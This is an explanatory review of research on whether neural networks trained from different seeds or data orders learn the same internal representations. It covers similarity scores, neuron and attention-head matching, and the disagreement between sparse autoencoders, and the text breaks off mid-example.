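# Do neural networks trained on the same data converge to the same internal representations?

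## What would it mean for two networks to have the same representation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels or passages of text with the word that comes next. Two training runs on the same examples usually end with different weights but much the same performance. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights. Each network correctly labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the photographs in the validation set.

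Although their outputs agree this closely, the four networks might have arrived at one internal description of a photograph or at four unrelated descriptions that work equally well. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that if two networks give different outputs, their internals must differ somewhere (unless the last layer alone explains the difference), but similar outputs can come from quite different internals. So researchers have to compare the internals directly, and they first have to decide what counts as the same.

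### Layers, activations, features and seeds

A neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers, each made up of units (also called neurons). A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer of 500 units therefore turns any input into a list of 500 numbers, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. "Representation" can also mean the function that maps inputs to these lists.

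Each photograph's list of 500 numbers, one per unit, gives the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A thousand photographs give a cloud of a thousand points, which researchers write as a matrix X with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as an edge, a curve or a dog's head. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as directions in activation space, or weighted combinations of units. Sometimes the direction runs along a single axis, so one unit represents the feature. InceptionV1, the vision network the paper studies most, has units that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. It also has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A unit that mixes features in this way is a poor choice to look for in another network.

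Before training starts, a program sets the network's weights at random and usually shuffles the examples. The seed is the number that determines these random choices. Changing only the seed is about the least demanding test of convergence, because the data, the network's design and the training method stay the same.

### Why the weights are no use for the comparison

The obvious approach is to lay the two lists of weights side by side. A very small network shows why this fails. Suppose it has two units in its hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and computes

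f(x) = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

Swapping the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, reorders the two terms without changing their sum, so the network computes the same function with a different list of weights. The same is true for a layer of any size if one multiplies the incoming weights and constants by a permutation matrix P (a matrix that only reorders) and the outgoing weights by its inverse. A layer of n units has n! orderings. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues trained has 96 units and so about 10¹⁵⁰ orderings, and nothing in the training favours one over another. This may be part of why averaging the weights of separately trained networks works badly. Li and colleagues suggested that the corresponding units might have to be matched first.

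ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Doubling the weights and the constant that feed a unit doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect on the next layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out in general which linear changes before an activation function have an equivalent invertible change after it. For ReLU, these are exactly the reorderings of units combined with positive rescalings of single units.

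Rotations are not on that list because rotating the sums before ReLU can change which inputs the later layers can distinguish. For example, if a pair of units has sums of (−3, −1) for one input and (−1, −3) for another, ReLU sends both to (0, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives roughly (−1.41, −2.83) and (1.41, −2.83), which ReLU turns into (0, 0) and (1.41, 0). Later layers now receive different values for the two inputs, and a linear step could merge them again only by discarding the first unit's output entirely.

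Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a trained five-layer image network. They applied either a random reordering with rescaling or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest. The network lost significantly less accuracy after the reordering than after the rotation. So the axes of a ReLU layer are special, and it is reasonable to start a comparison with single units. The case for doing so is weaker elsewhere. When the same team removed the ReLU at the relevant point of a larger network, single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units.

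### A ladder of sameness

Researchers usually compare the networks' activations. They run both networks on the same inputs, collect the activations in matrices X and Y, and check whether some permitted transformation turns X into Y. If one does, the two representations belong to the same equivalence class and count as the same. Permitting more transformations makes this standard looser.

The strictest standard in common use permits only reordering, so each unit in one network must have a counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues tested for this by correlating the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the other, over the whole validation set. They then paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated unit in the other network, even if several units shared the same match. The second used the one-to-one assignment with the highest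 total correlation. Correlation does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations, which suits ReLU layers.

A looser standard counts two representations as the same if rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points turns one into the other. Individual units no longer have to match, but all distances and angles between inputs do. If one network places a husky close to a wolf and far from a teapot, the other must place them the same distances apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) defends this standard, while also allowing uniform rescaling, partly because distances between examples are similar in networks with different starting weights.

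A still looser standard treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Such a map can stretch and shear the cloud of points but not flatten it, so it preserves whatever a weighted sum of units can recover, but not distances. Raghu and co-workers argued for this standard in 2017 on the grounds that a following layer can undo any such map, so the map makes no difference to what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the map does affect how the network learns. Under gradient descent, the standard training method, a network learns directions with large variance first, so stretching a direction changes the course of training.

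The last standard ignores coordinates and requires only that each input have the same nearest neighbours in both clouds. Any two representations that agree up to rotation and uniform scale meet it, as do many pairs that no linear map relates. For example, rearranging the clusters in a cloud of tight, well-separated clusters leaves each point's nearest neighbours unchanged. But a linear stretch can change which points are nearest to each other, so sharing neighbours is neither stronger nor weaker than equality up to a linear map.

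### Three scores

Trained networks never match exactly at any of these levels, so researchers use scores that measure how close they come. Most of the literature uses three of these scores. In all the formulas, X and Y contain the activations of two networks on the same n inputs. CKA and canonical correlation also require first subtracting each column's mean.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, goes with the rotation standard. In its linear form, which Kornblith and colleagues recommend, it is

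CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² means the sum of the squared entries of M. The top line adds up the squared covariances (up to a constant) between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. One gets the same number by making a table of inner products between all pairs of inputs for each network and multiplying the two tables entry by entry. Rotation leaves such tables alone, and so it leaves CKA alone. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, reordering, uniform scale and any constant shift.

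CKA also nearly ignores directions with little variance, because it weights each direction by its variance. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated directions, one with a hundredth of the variance of the other, and a second network has only the larger one. CKA between them is still above 0.9999. A feature with this little variance can still matter a great deal for some task.

Canonical correlation analysis goes with the linear standard. It looks for the weighted sum of units in X and the weighted sum of units in Y that correlate most strongly, then for the next such pair, and so on:

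ρᵢ = max corr(Xaᵢ, Ybᵢ), with Xaᵢ and Ybᵢ uncorrelated with all earlier sums from their own network

The usual summary is the average (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, where p is the number of units in the narrower network. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's representation doesn't change this average, so a match between two low-variance directions counts as much as a match between two high-variance ones.

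Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same value for all representations of full rank, because a linear map can then turn any one of them into any other. They also tested whether each score could match a layer in one network to the same layer in another, using ten image networks that differed in their starting weights. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time and mean canonical correlation 1.4 per cent. On Transformers, the design behind today's language models, every score they tried passed. The test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most alike, so citing it as proof of convergence would be circular, but it does show that CKA detects a regularity that canonical correlation misses.

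The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, goes with shared neighbours. Write N_X(i) for the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) for the set in the second. Then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbours in common. The score ignores the order of the neighbours within each set and everything about inputs further away. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose it for that reason: exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates may not be worth measuring. A raw score needs a baseline, though. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, two unrelated representations share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by luck, so a score of 0.1 is low in absolute terms and ten times chance.

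### A worked example

Three inputs and two units are enough to make the scores differ. Suppose inputs A, B and C produce activations (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each unit's mean activation across the inputs is already zero.

Rotating the three points by 45 degrees gives activations of about (1.41, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Both new units correlate at 0.87 with the original horizontal unit and at 0.5, ignoring sign, with the vertical one. No unit has an exact counterpart any longer, and any one-to-one matching has one pair at 0.87 and one at 0.5. But CKA between the original and rotated activations is exactly 1, because rotation doesn't change the triangle's shape.

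Stretching the vertical axis of the original points threefold gives (2, 0), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Each unit correlates perfectly with its original, since correlation doesn't depend on scale. For CKA, XᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 6 and 18, and YᵀX has 6 and 6, with zeros everywhere else. The numerator is 36 + 36 = 72 and the denominator is √40 · √360 = 120, so CKA is 0.6.

The stretch also changes which points are nearest neighbours. B and C started 2 apart, closer to each other than to A. After the stretch they are 6 apart, and both are nearest to A, which is about 4.2 from each.

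| Score | Rotated by 45° | Vertical axis stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with an original unit | 0.87 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

(A is equally far from B and C throughout, and the table breaks the tie the same way each time.) The perfect canonical correlations are uninformative here. Once each unit's mean activation is subtracted, activations on three inputs can vary in only two independent ways, so any two units whose activations aren't multiples of each other cover all of that variation. A network with random activations would almost certainly score 1 as well.

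### The same algorithm is another matter

All of these standards compare a layer's activations without comparing the steps that produced them. Two computer programs can return the same sorted list even if one inserts items and the other merges shorter lists, and comparing their final outputs would not reveal the difference. For networks, Olah and colleagues use the word circuit for a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for instance, a curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through positive weights arranged along the curve. To show that two networks share this circuit, one would have to find matching features in several layers of both networks and the same pattern of weights between those features.

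Two units can have a high correlation score and still detect different features. A detector for fur and a detector for whole dogs will correlate strongly over a set of ordinary photographs, because most dogs in photographs have fur. The correlation shows only that the two units behave alike on that dataset, and photographs of bald dogs or fur coats might separate them.

### From convergent learning to universality

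Researchers were comparing networks' internals at least as early as 2000, when Laakso and Cottrell published a paper that Kornblith and colleagues name among their forerunners. In 2015, Li and colleagues gave the question its modern form and the name "convergent learning". Their definition already included two standards: networks converge if their features are individually similar, or if groups of features span similar low-dimensional spaces.

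Olah and colleagues introduced the word "universality" to this debate in March 2020. The last of their three deliberately speculative claims was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This claim covers networks with different designs and training data, not just different seeds, and it includes algorithms as well as features. They called their own evidence anecdotal. It consisted mainly of curve detectors and a few other low-level features that turned up in several vision networks. They wrote that researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features if universality holds, but would have to study a handful of important models one at a time if it mostly fails.

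The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has since extended the claim to networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. The claim has also become something for theorists to explain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts universal behaviour, including common representations across models, among five lines of work that point towards such a theory.

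### What a claim of convergence has to state

Over the years, researchers have used "the same" to mean matched units, distances, subspaces, neighbours or circuits. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that this inconsistency is a substantive problem. The hypothesis in their title is that networks encode features linearly, usually as directions. They say a claim about representations is incomplete until it names the object being compared, the procedure that extracts it, the property it is claimed to have, and the group of transformations that count as mere changes of description. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo.

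Whether two networks count as converged depends on which transformations between their representations are allowed. If every invertible linear map is allowed, convergence is close to trivial for wide layers compared on few inputs, by the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues. If only transformations that keep absolute distances are allowed, models with different widths and training objectives will almost never converge. The same pair of networks can therefore pass one test and fail the other. The claim that two networks have converged is neither true nor false until we specify the object being compared, the equivalence class, and the inputs. The inputs matter because two representations can agree on one set and differ on another.

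The architecture also limits the choice of group. In plain attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates one word to another, each word yields a query vector and a key vector, and only the inner products of queries with keys affect the output. If we triple the first coordinate of every query and divide the first coordinate of every key by three, the output stays the same. But the angles and distances among the keys change, so a CKA or mKNN score taken on the keys can change as well. Such a score partly reflects an arbitrary scaling of the weights. (Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, allows fewer such changes but still allows some.) Yao and colleagues conclude that the group must include at least the transformations that, because of the architecture, don't affect the network's output. These transformations differ from one part of the network to another.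 For example, rescaling the queries and keys doesn't change the Transformer's main stream of activations, from which the queries and keys are computed.

The argument is right about the slogan but a little too critical of the studies. Anyone who reports a CKA score has chosen an equivalence class, knowingly or not, and the score has a definite meaning relative to that class. Yao and colleagues themselves observe that existing tests mostly use classes close to rotation plus uniform scaling. The argument doesn't establish which standard is right, because that depends on the purpose. Reusing a single unit's label in another network requires the units to match, but a much weaker standard is enough for someone willing to fit a linear map between the two networks first.

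A sceptic might answer that a trained network has one particular set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that network even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this. But that fact is about a single training run, and anyone who wants to generalise beyond that run has to show that the geometry stays stable when the seed changes.

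## Do networks that differ only in random seed or data order learn the same features?

Networks that differ only in random seed or data order learn only some of the same features. When researchers retrain a network with a new seed, its common features usually reappear, and its first layers match the original more closely than its middle ones do. Most individual units don't reappear, and a feature that matters for only a few inputs may have no counterpart in the second network.

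### Matching units in image networks

Li and colleagues first compared single units across four image classifiers. Each classifier has five convolutional layers, which apply small pattern detectors at every position in the image, followed by three ordinary layers. They paired each unit with its most correlated unit in another network, allowing several units to share a partner. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

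For most units, the one-to-one assignment picked the same partner as the free choice. Where it picked a different one, the match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the networks use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, the one-to-one assignment leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

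The average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so the team also matched units by mutual information, which measures how much information one activation gives about another, whether or not their relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same under both measures.

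They then looked for groups of units by predicting each unit in one network from a handful of units in the other, and by sorting the units of both networks into clusters. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but the units within a group divide up the subspace differently in each network.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned this idea into an exact definition. Take a set X of units from one network and a set Y from the same layer of the other, and write z_u for the list of unit u's activations over all the test inputs. The two sets match if every unit in each is nearly a weighted sum of the units in the other:

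dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every x in X, and likewise for every y in Y with the roles exchanged

Here span(z_Y) is the set of all weighted sums of the activations in Y, and dist is the length of the part of z_x that the best such sum leaves unexplained. With ε = 0.5, for example, the unexplained part can account for up to a quarter of the squared length of z_x.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so any two layers have a single largest one. To find it, one starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly deletes any unit that the other layer's remaining units can't reproduce, until no more need deleting. Wang and colleagues also proved that every match is a union of smallest pieces, which can't be split further. Two units that detect the same thing form a piece with one unit on each side. A pair of units and its copy rotated by 45 degrees form a piece with two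 units on each side.

Wang and colleagues found very low similarity between networks trained from different seeds in almost all the convolutional layers they tested. If the networks shared most of their subspaces, the largest match should contain most of a layer.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues looked for corresponding groups of units and found some, whereas Wang and colleagues used a pass-or-fail test to measure how much of the layer corresponds. When ε is small, a unit that the other network reproduces only roughly fails the test, and removing it leaves fewer units for reproducing the rest. The test also weights all units equally, even those with tiny activations. The later result is therefore evidence against the layers being nearly equal up to a linear map, but they could still overlap heavily in the directions with the most variance. That would explain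 why Kornblith and colleagues could use CKA to recognise corresponding layers across seeds almost every time.

### Neurons in language models

Most tests on language models use either GPT-2, a family of Transformers that OpenAI released in 2019, or Pythia, a family of open models published with several random seeds and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Between their attention layers are layers of ordinary units, which papers usually call neurons.

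Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. With nearly 100,000 candidates, the best correlation will be well above zero even by luck, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model:

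excess(i) = average over the other models of [max corr(i, neuron) − max corr(i, random mixture of neurons)]

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 per cent, qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small.

These percentages count shared neurons rather than shared features. If both networks have a feature but spread it over many neurons, random mixtures may track it about as well as any single neuron does, in which case the subtraction removes it. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such features. The threshold also matters, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test on five seeds of GPT-2 small with fewer tokens. After 300,000 training steps, they found 5.71 per cent of neurons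 universal at a threshold of 0.5, but 11.33 per cent at 0.4 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6.

Still, the neurons that recur are unusual in that they fire rarely and strongly, as one would expect of a neuron devoted to a single feature, and most have a clear interpretation. Some respond to one particular word, to any token that follows a comma, to plurals, or to places in Canada. Gurnee and colleagues found a universal neuron for 18 of the 26 letters, each responding to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. A neuron with a good match in one seed usually had a good match in all of them. The best and worst of a universal neuron's four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average.

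In GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years, become increasingly common from about halfway through the network. Near the very end, neurons that lower such probabilities predominate. This profile was nearly the same in all five seeds, so networks can have a very similar mix of neuron types at a given depth even where a particular neuron in one has no counterpart in another.

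Universal neurons appear early in training, and most of them remain universal. Their share in GPT-2 small rose only from 4.74 per cent at 100,000 steps to 5.71 per cent at 300,000, and Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. They also found that setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero worsened the model's predictions far more than doing the same to all the other neurons. Taken literally, this means that about 94 per cent of the neurons outside the attention layers are nearly dispensable, a result surprising enough to need replication before anyone relies on it.

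### Attention heads appear on schedule but in different places

An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head determines how much every token draws on each earlier token. The order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of units, but relabelling can't move a head from one layer to another. If a head is in layer 3 with one seed and in layer 4 with another, the two networks differ in more than labelling.

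Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found this in nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million parameters. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the first word shows whether "lamb" means the meat or the animal, and looked for the attention head that attended most strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. In the main release of the model, disabling the heads they had identified made it worse at telling the meanings apart. They didn't repeat that step on the nine seeds, so the comparison across seeds doesn't test whether the heads help the model tell the meanings apart.

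A simpler kind of head, which attends to the immediately preceding token, gives a similar result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked such heads in nine seeds at each of four sizes, up to 410 million parameters. They emerged around step 1,000 in every model, but their positions in the network varied. Among models of the same size, the growth curves of different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. The shared time of emergence is better evidence than this correlation, because any two curves that stay flat and then climb at about the same time will correlate strongly.

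Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran the largest test of this kind by number of networks. They trained 26 designs, using 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each GPT-2 small design. For each head, they recorded the table of attention from every token to every other on a set of prompts. They searched the same layer of a retrained network for the head with the most similar table, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional tables and 0 for tables with no overlap. In one eight-layer model, the average best match fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the last layer. Li and colleagues had seen a similar dip in the middle layers of their image networks.

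The score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text. Two otherwise unrelated heads that both do this will have similar tables, so chance agreement is well above zero, and the middle layers may match less well than 0.70 suggests. Longer prompts, which leave more room for heads to differ, did lower the scores.

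The training recipe also matters. Bali and colleagues replaced Adam, a common training algorithm, with AdamW, a variant that steadily shrinks the weights during training. Heads in the deeper models then matched much better across seeds, while prediction quality hardly changed. So some of the mismatch between seeds can be avoided without changing the data or the task.

Each attention layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Bali and colleagues report that this stream was more stable across seeds than the attention heads that feed it. They measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the finding is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to nearly the same total.

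Work on somewhat larger models shows that heads can change roles even within one training run. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M make a verb agree with its subject when another phrase stands between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". According to a summary in *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), accuracy settles by step 2,000, but in every seed the heads responsible keep changing after that. The number of neurons responsible falls from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persist. The same summary describes work that traced 906 facts to individual neurons in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart, the top 1 per cent of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2 per cent.

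If one network doesn't keep a fact in the same neurons, there is little reason to expect networks trained from different seeds to store it in matching neurons. This is consistent with the persistence Nandan and colleagues found, because they tested whether a neuron still had a counterpart in another model, not whether it still carried a given fact. None of these comparisons across seeds used models larger than 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current leading models.

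### Common cases and rare ones

Some features may recur more than others partly because they are useful more often. Li and colleagues interpreted their unmatched units as rare features that networks don't always learn. But their matching shows only that no single unit in the other network corresponds to an unmatched unit, and a group of units might. Studies of what networks get right, and when, offer some indirect support for the idea that how often a feature is useful matters.

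Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet. After each pass through the data, they calculated the share of networks that labelled each photograph correctly. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, so at any given stage the networks labelled largely the same photographs correctly. If the networks had learned independently, the shares would have clustered around the average accuracy. Even networks trained on different random samples of the data came to label the test photographs correctly in almost the same order.

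The shared order in which networks learn examples seems to depend on structure in natural data that makes some examples easier for these networks than others. The training algorithm alone doesn't produce a shared order. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, different networks memorised the examples in different orders. They also built artificial datasets that networks learned well but in no common order.

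Language models trained with different random seeds become more alike at some stages of training and less alike at others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models of several sizes, with five seeds per size. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The models' predictions became more alike until about step 256, when they did little more than reproduce overall word frequencies. The predictions then grew sharply less alike until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though every model's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again.

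By the end of training, networks with different seeds made similar predictions on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On infrequent tokens, their predictions were less similar than before training, when every network gave nearly equal probability to every token. Fehlauer and colleagues measured outputs, not representations, but networks with different outputs must differ internally, if only in the last layer. Rare words are therefore a sensible place to look for features that seeds don't share.

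### The same data in a different order

A new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. To separate the two, Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, kept the initial weights fixed and drastically changed the data order. The networks were small image classifiers with two convolutional layers and a 128-unit layer before the output, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

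Each experiment uses a pair of networks with identical starting weights. One trains for ten passes on the digits 0 to 4 and then for ten passes on 5 to 9. The other trains on the two groups in the opposite order. Networks trained this way tend to forget the earlier group, so comparing them at this point would mostly show which digits came last. Both networks therefore continue training on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, in the same batches.

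Mutlu scores the remaining difference as

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

where CKA₁ compares the second convolutional layer of the two networks and CKA₂ compares the 128-unit layer. H is 0 if both layers agree up to rotation and scale. A pair counts as matched in behaviour once both networks are at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this standard within 10,000 updates of the shared training.

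| Stage of shared training | Pairs | Mean H | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| When accuracy first matched | 16 | 0.139 | 0.127–0.153 |
| After 10,000 updates | 20 | 0.153 | 0.144–0.164 |
| After 50,000 updates | 5 | 0.190 | 0.161–0.219 |
| When accuracy first matched, rotated-digit version | 5 | 0.162 | 0.141–0.182 |

The 50,000 updates amount to about 128 passes through the shared images. For the five pairs that Mutlu trained this long, H rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190. With so few pairs, the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and Mutlu claims only that the gap didn't shrink towards zero. One plausible reason is that the updates become very small once both networks fit nearly all the training images, and nothing else in this set-up makes the two representations more similar.

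The networks also seemed to make mostly different mistakes. After 10,000 updates, their average error rates were 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent of images.

The last row of the table comes from a check on whether the effect depends on learning different digits at different times. Here both groups contain all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, and the gap remains. Mutlu also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through. At the same learning rate, this lowered H after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. H fell in all five pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on the usual tests.

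To test whether the gap affects what can be read from the networks, Mutlu froze them and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use only weighted sums of activations, on the 128-unit layer. With 500 labelled examples per digit, probes on the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points on average, well within the half-point margin Mutlu had set for practical equivalence. With 50 examples per digit, probes on the network that had seen 0 to 4 first were 0.58 points more accurate. So the arrangement of the information had a small effect on how easily a probe could learn from few examples.

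The design nearly guarantees the result with ample labels. Each network's output layer computes its prediction of the digit from weighted sums of those 128 units, so if two networks are equally accurate, the digit must be recoverable from both by weighted sums. A harder test would probe for something the networks were never trained to predict, such as the slant of the handwriting.

Mutlu acknowledges that the study covers only one small network, one easy dataset and one measure of similarity, and that it averages the convolutional activations over the image before comparing them. The experiments also lack two controls: pairs that saw the digits in the same order but with differently shuffled batches, and pairs that differed only in their starting weights. Without these, the results don't show how much of the 0.139 comes from the reversed order and how much is the ordinary difference between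 any two training runs.

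## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time they are trained?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network, differing only in their random seed, have only some features in common. In most tests the overlap is between about 30 and 65 per cent, though with some training recipes it is close to zero and with others about 80. This complicates the comparison of networks, because SAEs are the main tool for finding features that no single neuron represents. When SAEs trained on two different networks find different features, some of the difference must come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

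### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons mix features, as the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts does, partly because a network can encode more features than it has neurons. It represents them as slightly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Another network can hold the same features but mix them differently, so its neurons need not match those of the first.

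An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. The first network stays frozen, and the SAE learns to rewrite its activation vector h at one layer:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z of numbers that are zero or positive, and the function σ makes most of them zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero entry of z by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary. An entry of z, together with its encoder row and dictionary direction, is called a latent. The SAE learns these latents, which may or may not correspond to features of the network.

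Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (z₁ + z₂ + … )

where the second term penalises total activation and so keeps z sparse. Many recent SAEs use TopK instead, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, for example, the SAE has to describe each token's activations as a sum of at most 64 directions out of 8,192.

Researchers hope that the best dictionary under this constraint consists of the network's own features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compare an SAE trained on a full sample of activations with one trained on a random part of it. As the sample grows, the two dictionaries become identical apart from the order of the latents, provided that both SAEs have the same objective, the loss on each sample approaches the same long-run average, training finds the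 best dictionary, and all equally good dictionaries contain the same features (identifiability). So even with unlimited data, two SAEs can learn different features if training fails to find the best dictionary or if several different dictionaries are equally good.

### Retraining the SAE on one network

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; preprint 2025) measured how much the random seed affects the features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

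Latents, like neurons, have no natural order, so the first step is to pair them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the dictionary directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired the same two latents and both cosines reached 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees). This threshold is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

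The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents by this test. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unpaired latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses features that another would have found. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model was right 86.5 per cent of the time about whether a passage activated the latent. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages.

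The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised k, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK ones. The share of common features therefore depends on how the SAEs are trained, so any comparison between networks needs its own baseline. If two SAEs of one network share 42 per cent of their latents, a 42 per cent match between two networks is about the highest the method could produce.

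### A plane with arbitrary axes

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. But a small example shows that SAEs can disagree even if training works perfectly.

Suppose that part of a network's activation space is a plane, and that the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in it. An SAE can only add directions, never subtract them, so it needs at least three to reach every point. One seed might produce directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might produce directions at 60, 180 and 300. Write u₀ for the direction at 0 degrees, and so on. The point at 30 degrees is then

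1.15 u₀ + 0.58 u₁₂₀ in the first dictionary

1.15 u₆₀ + 0.58 u₃₀₀ in the second

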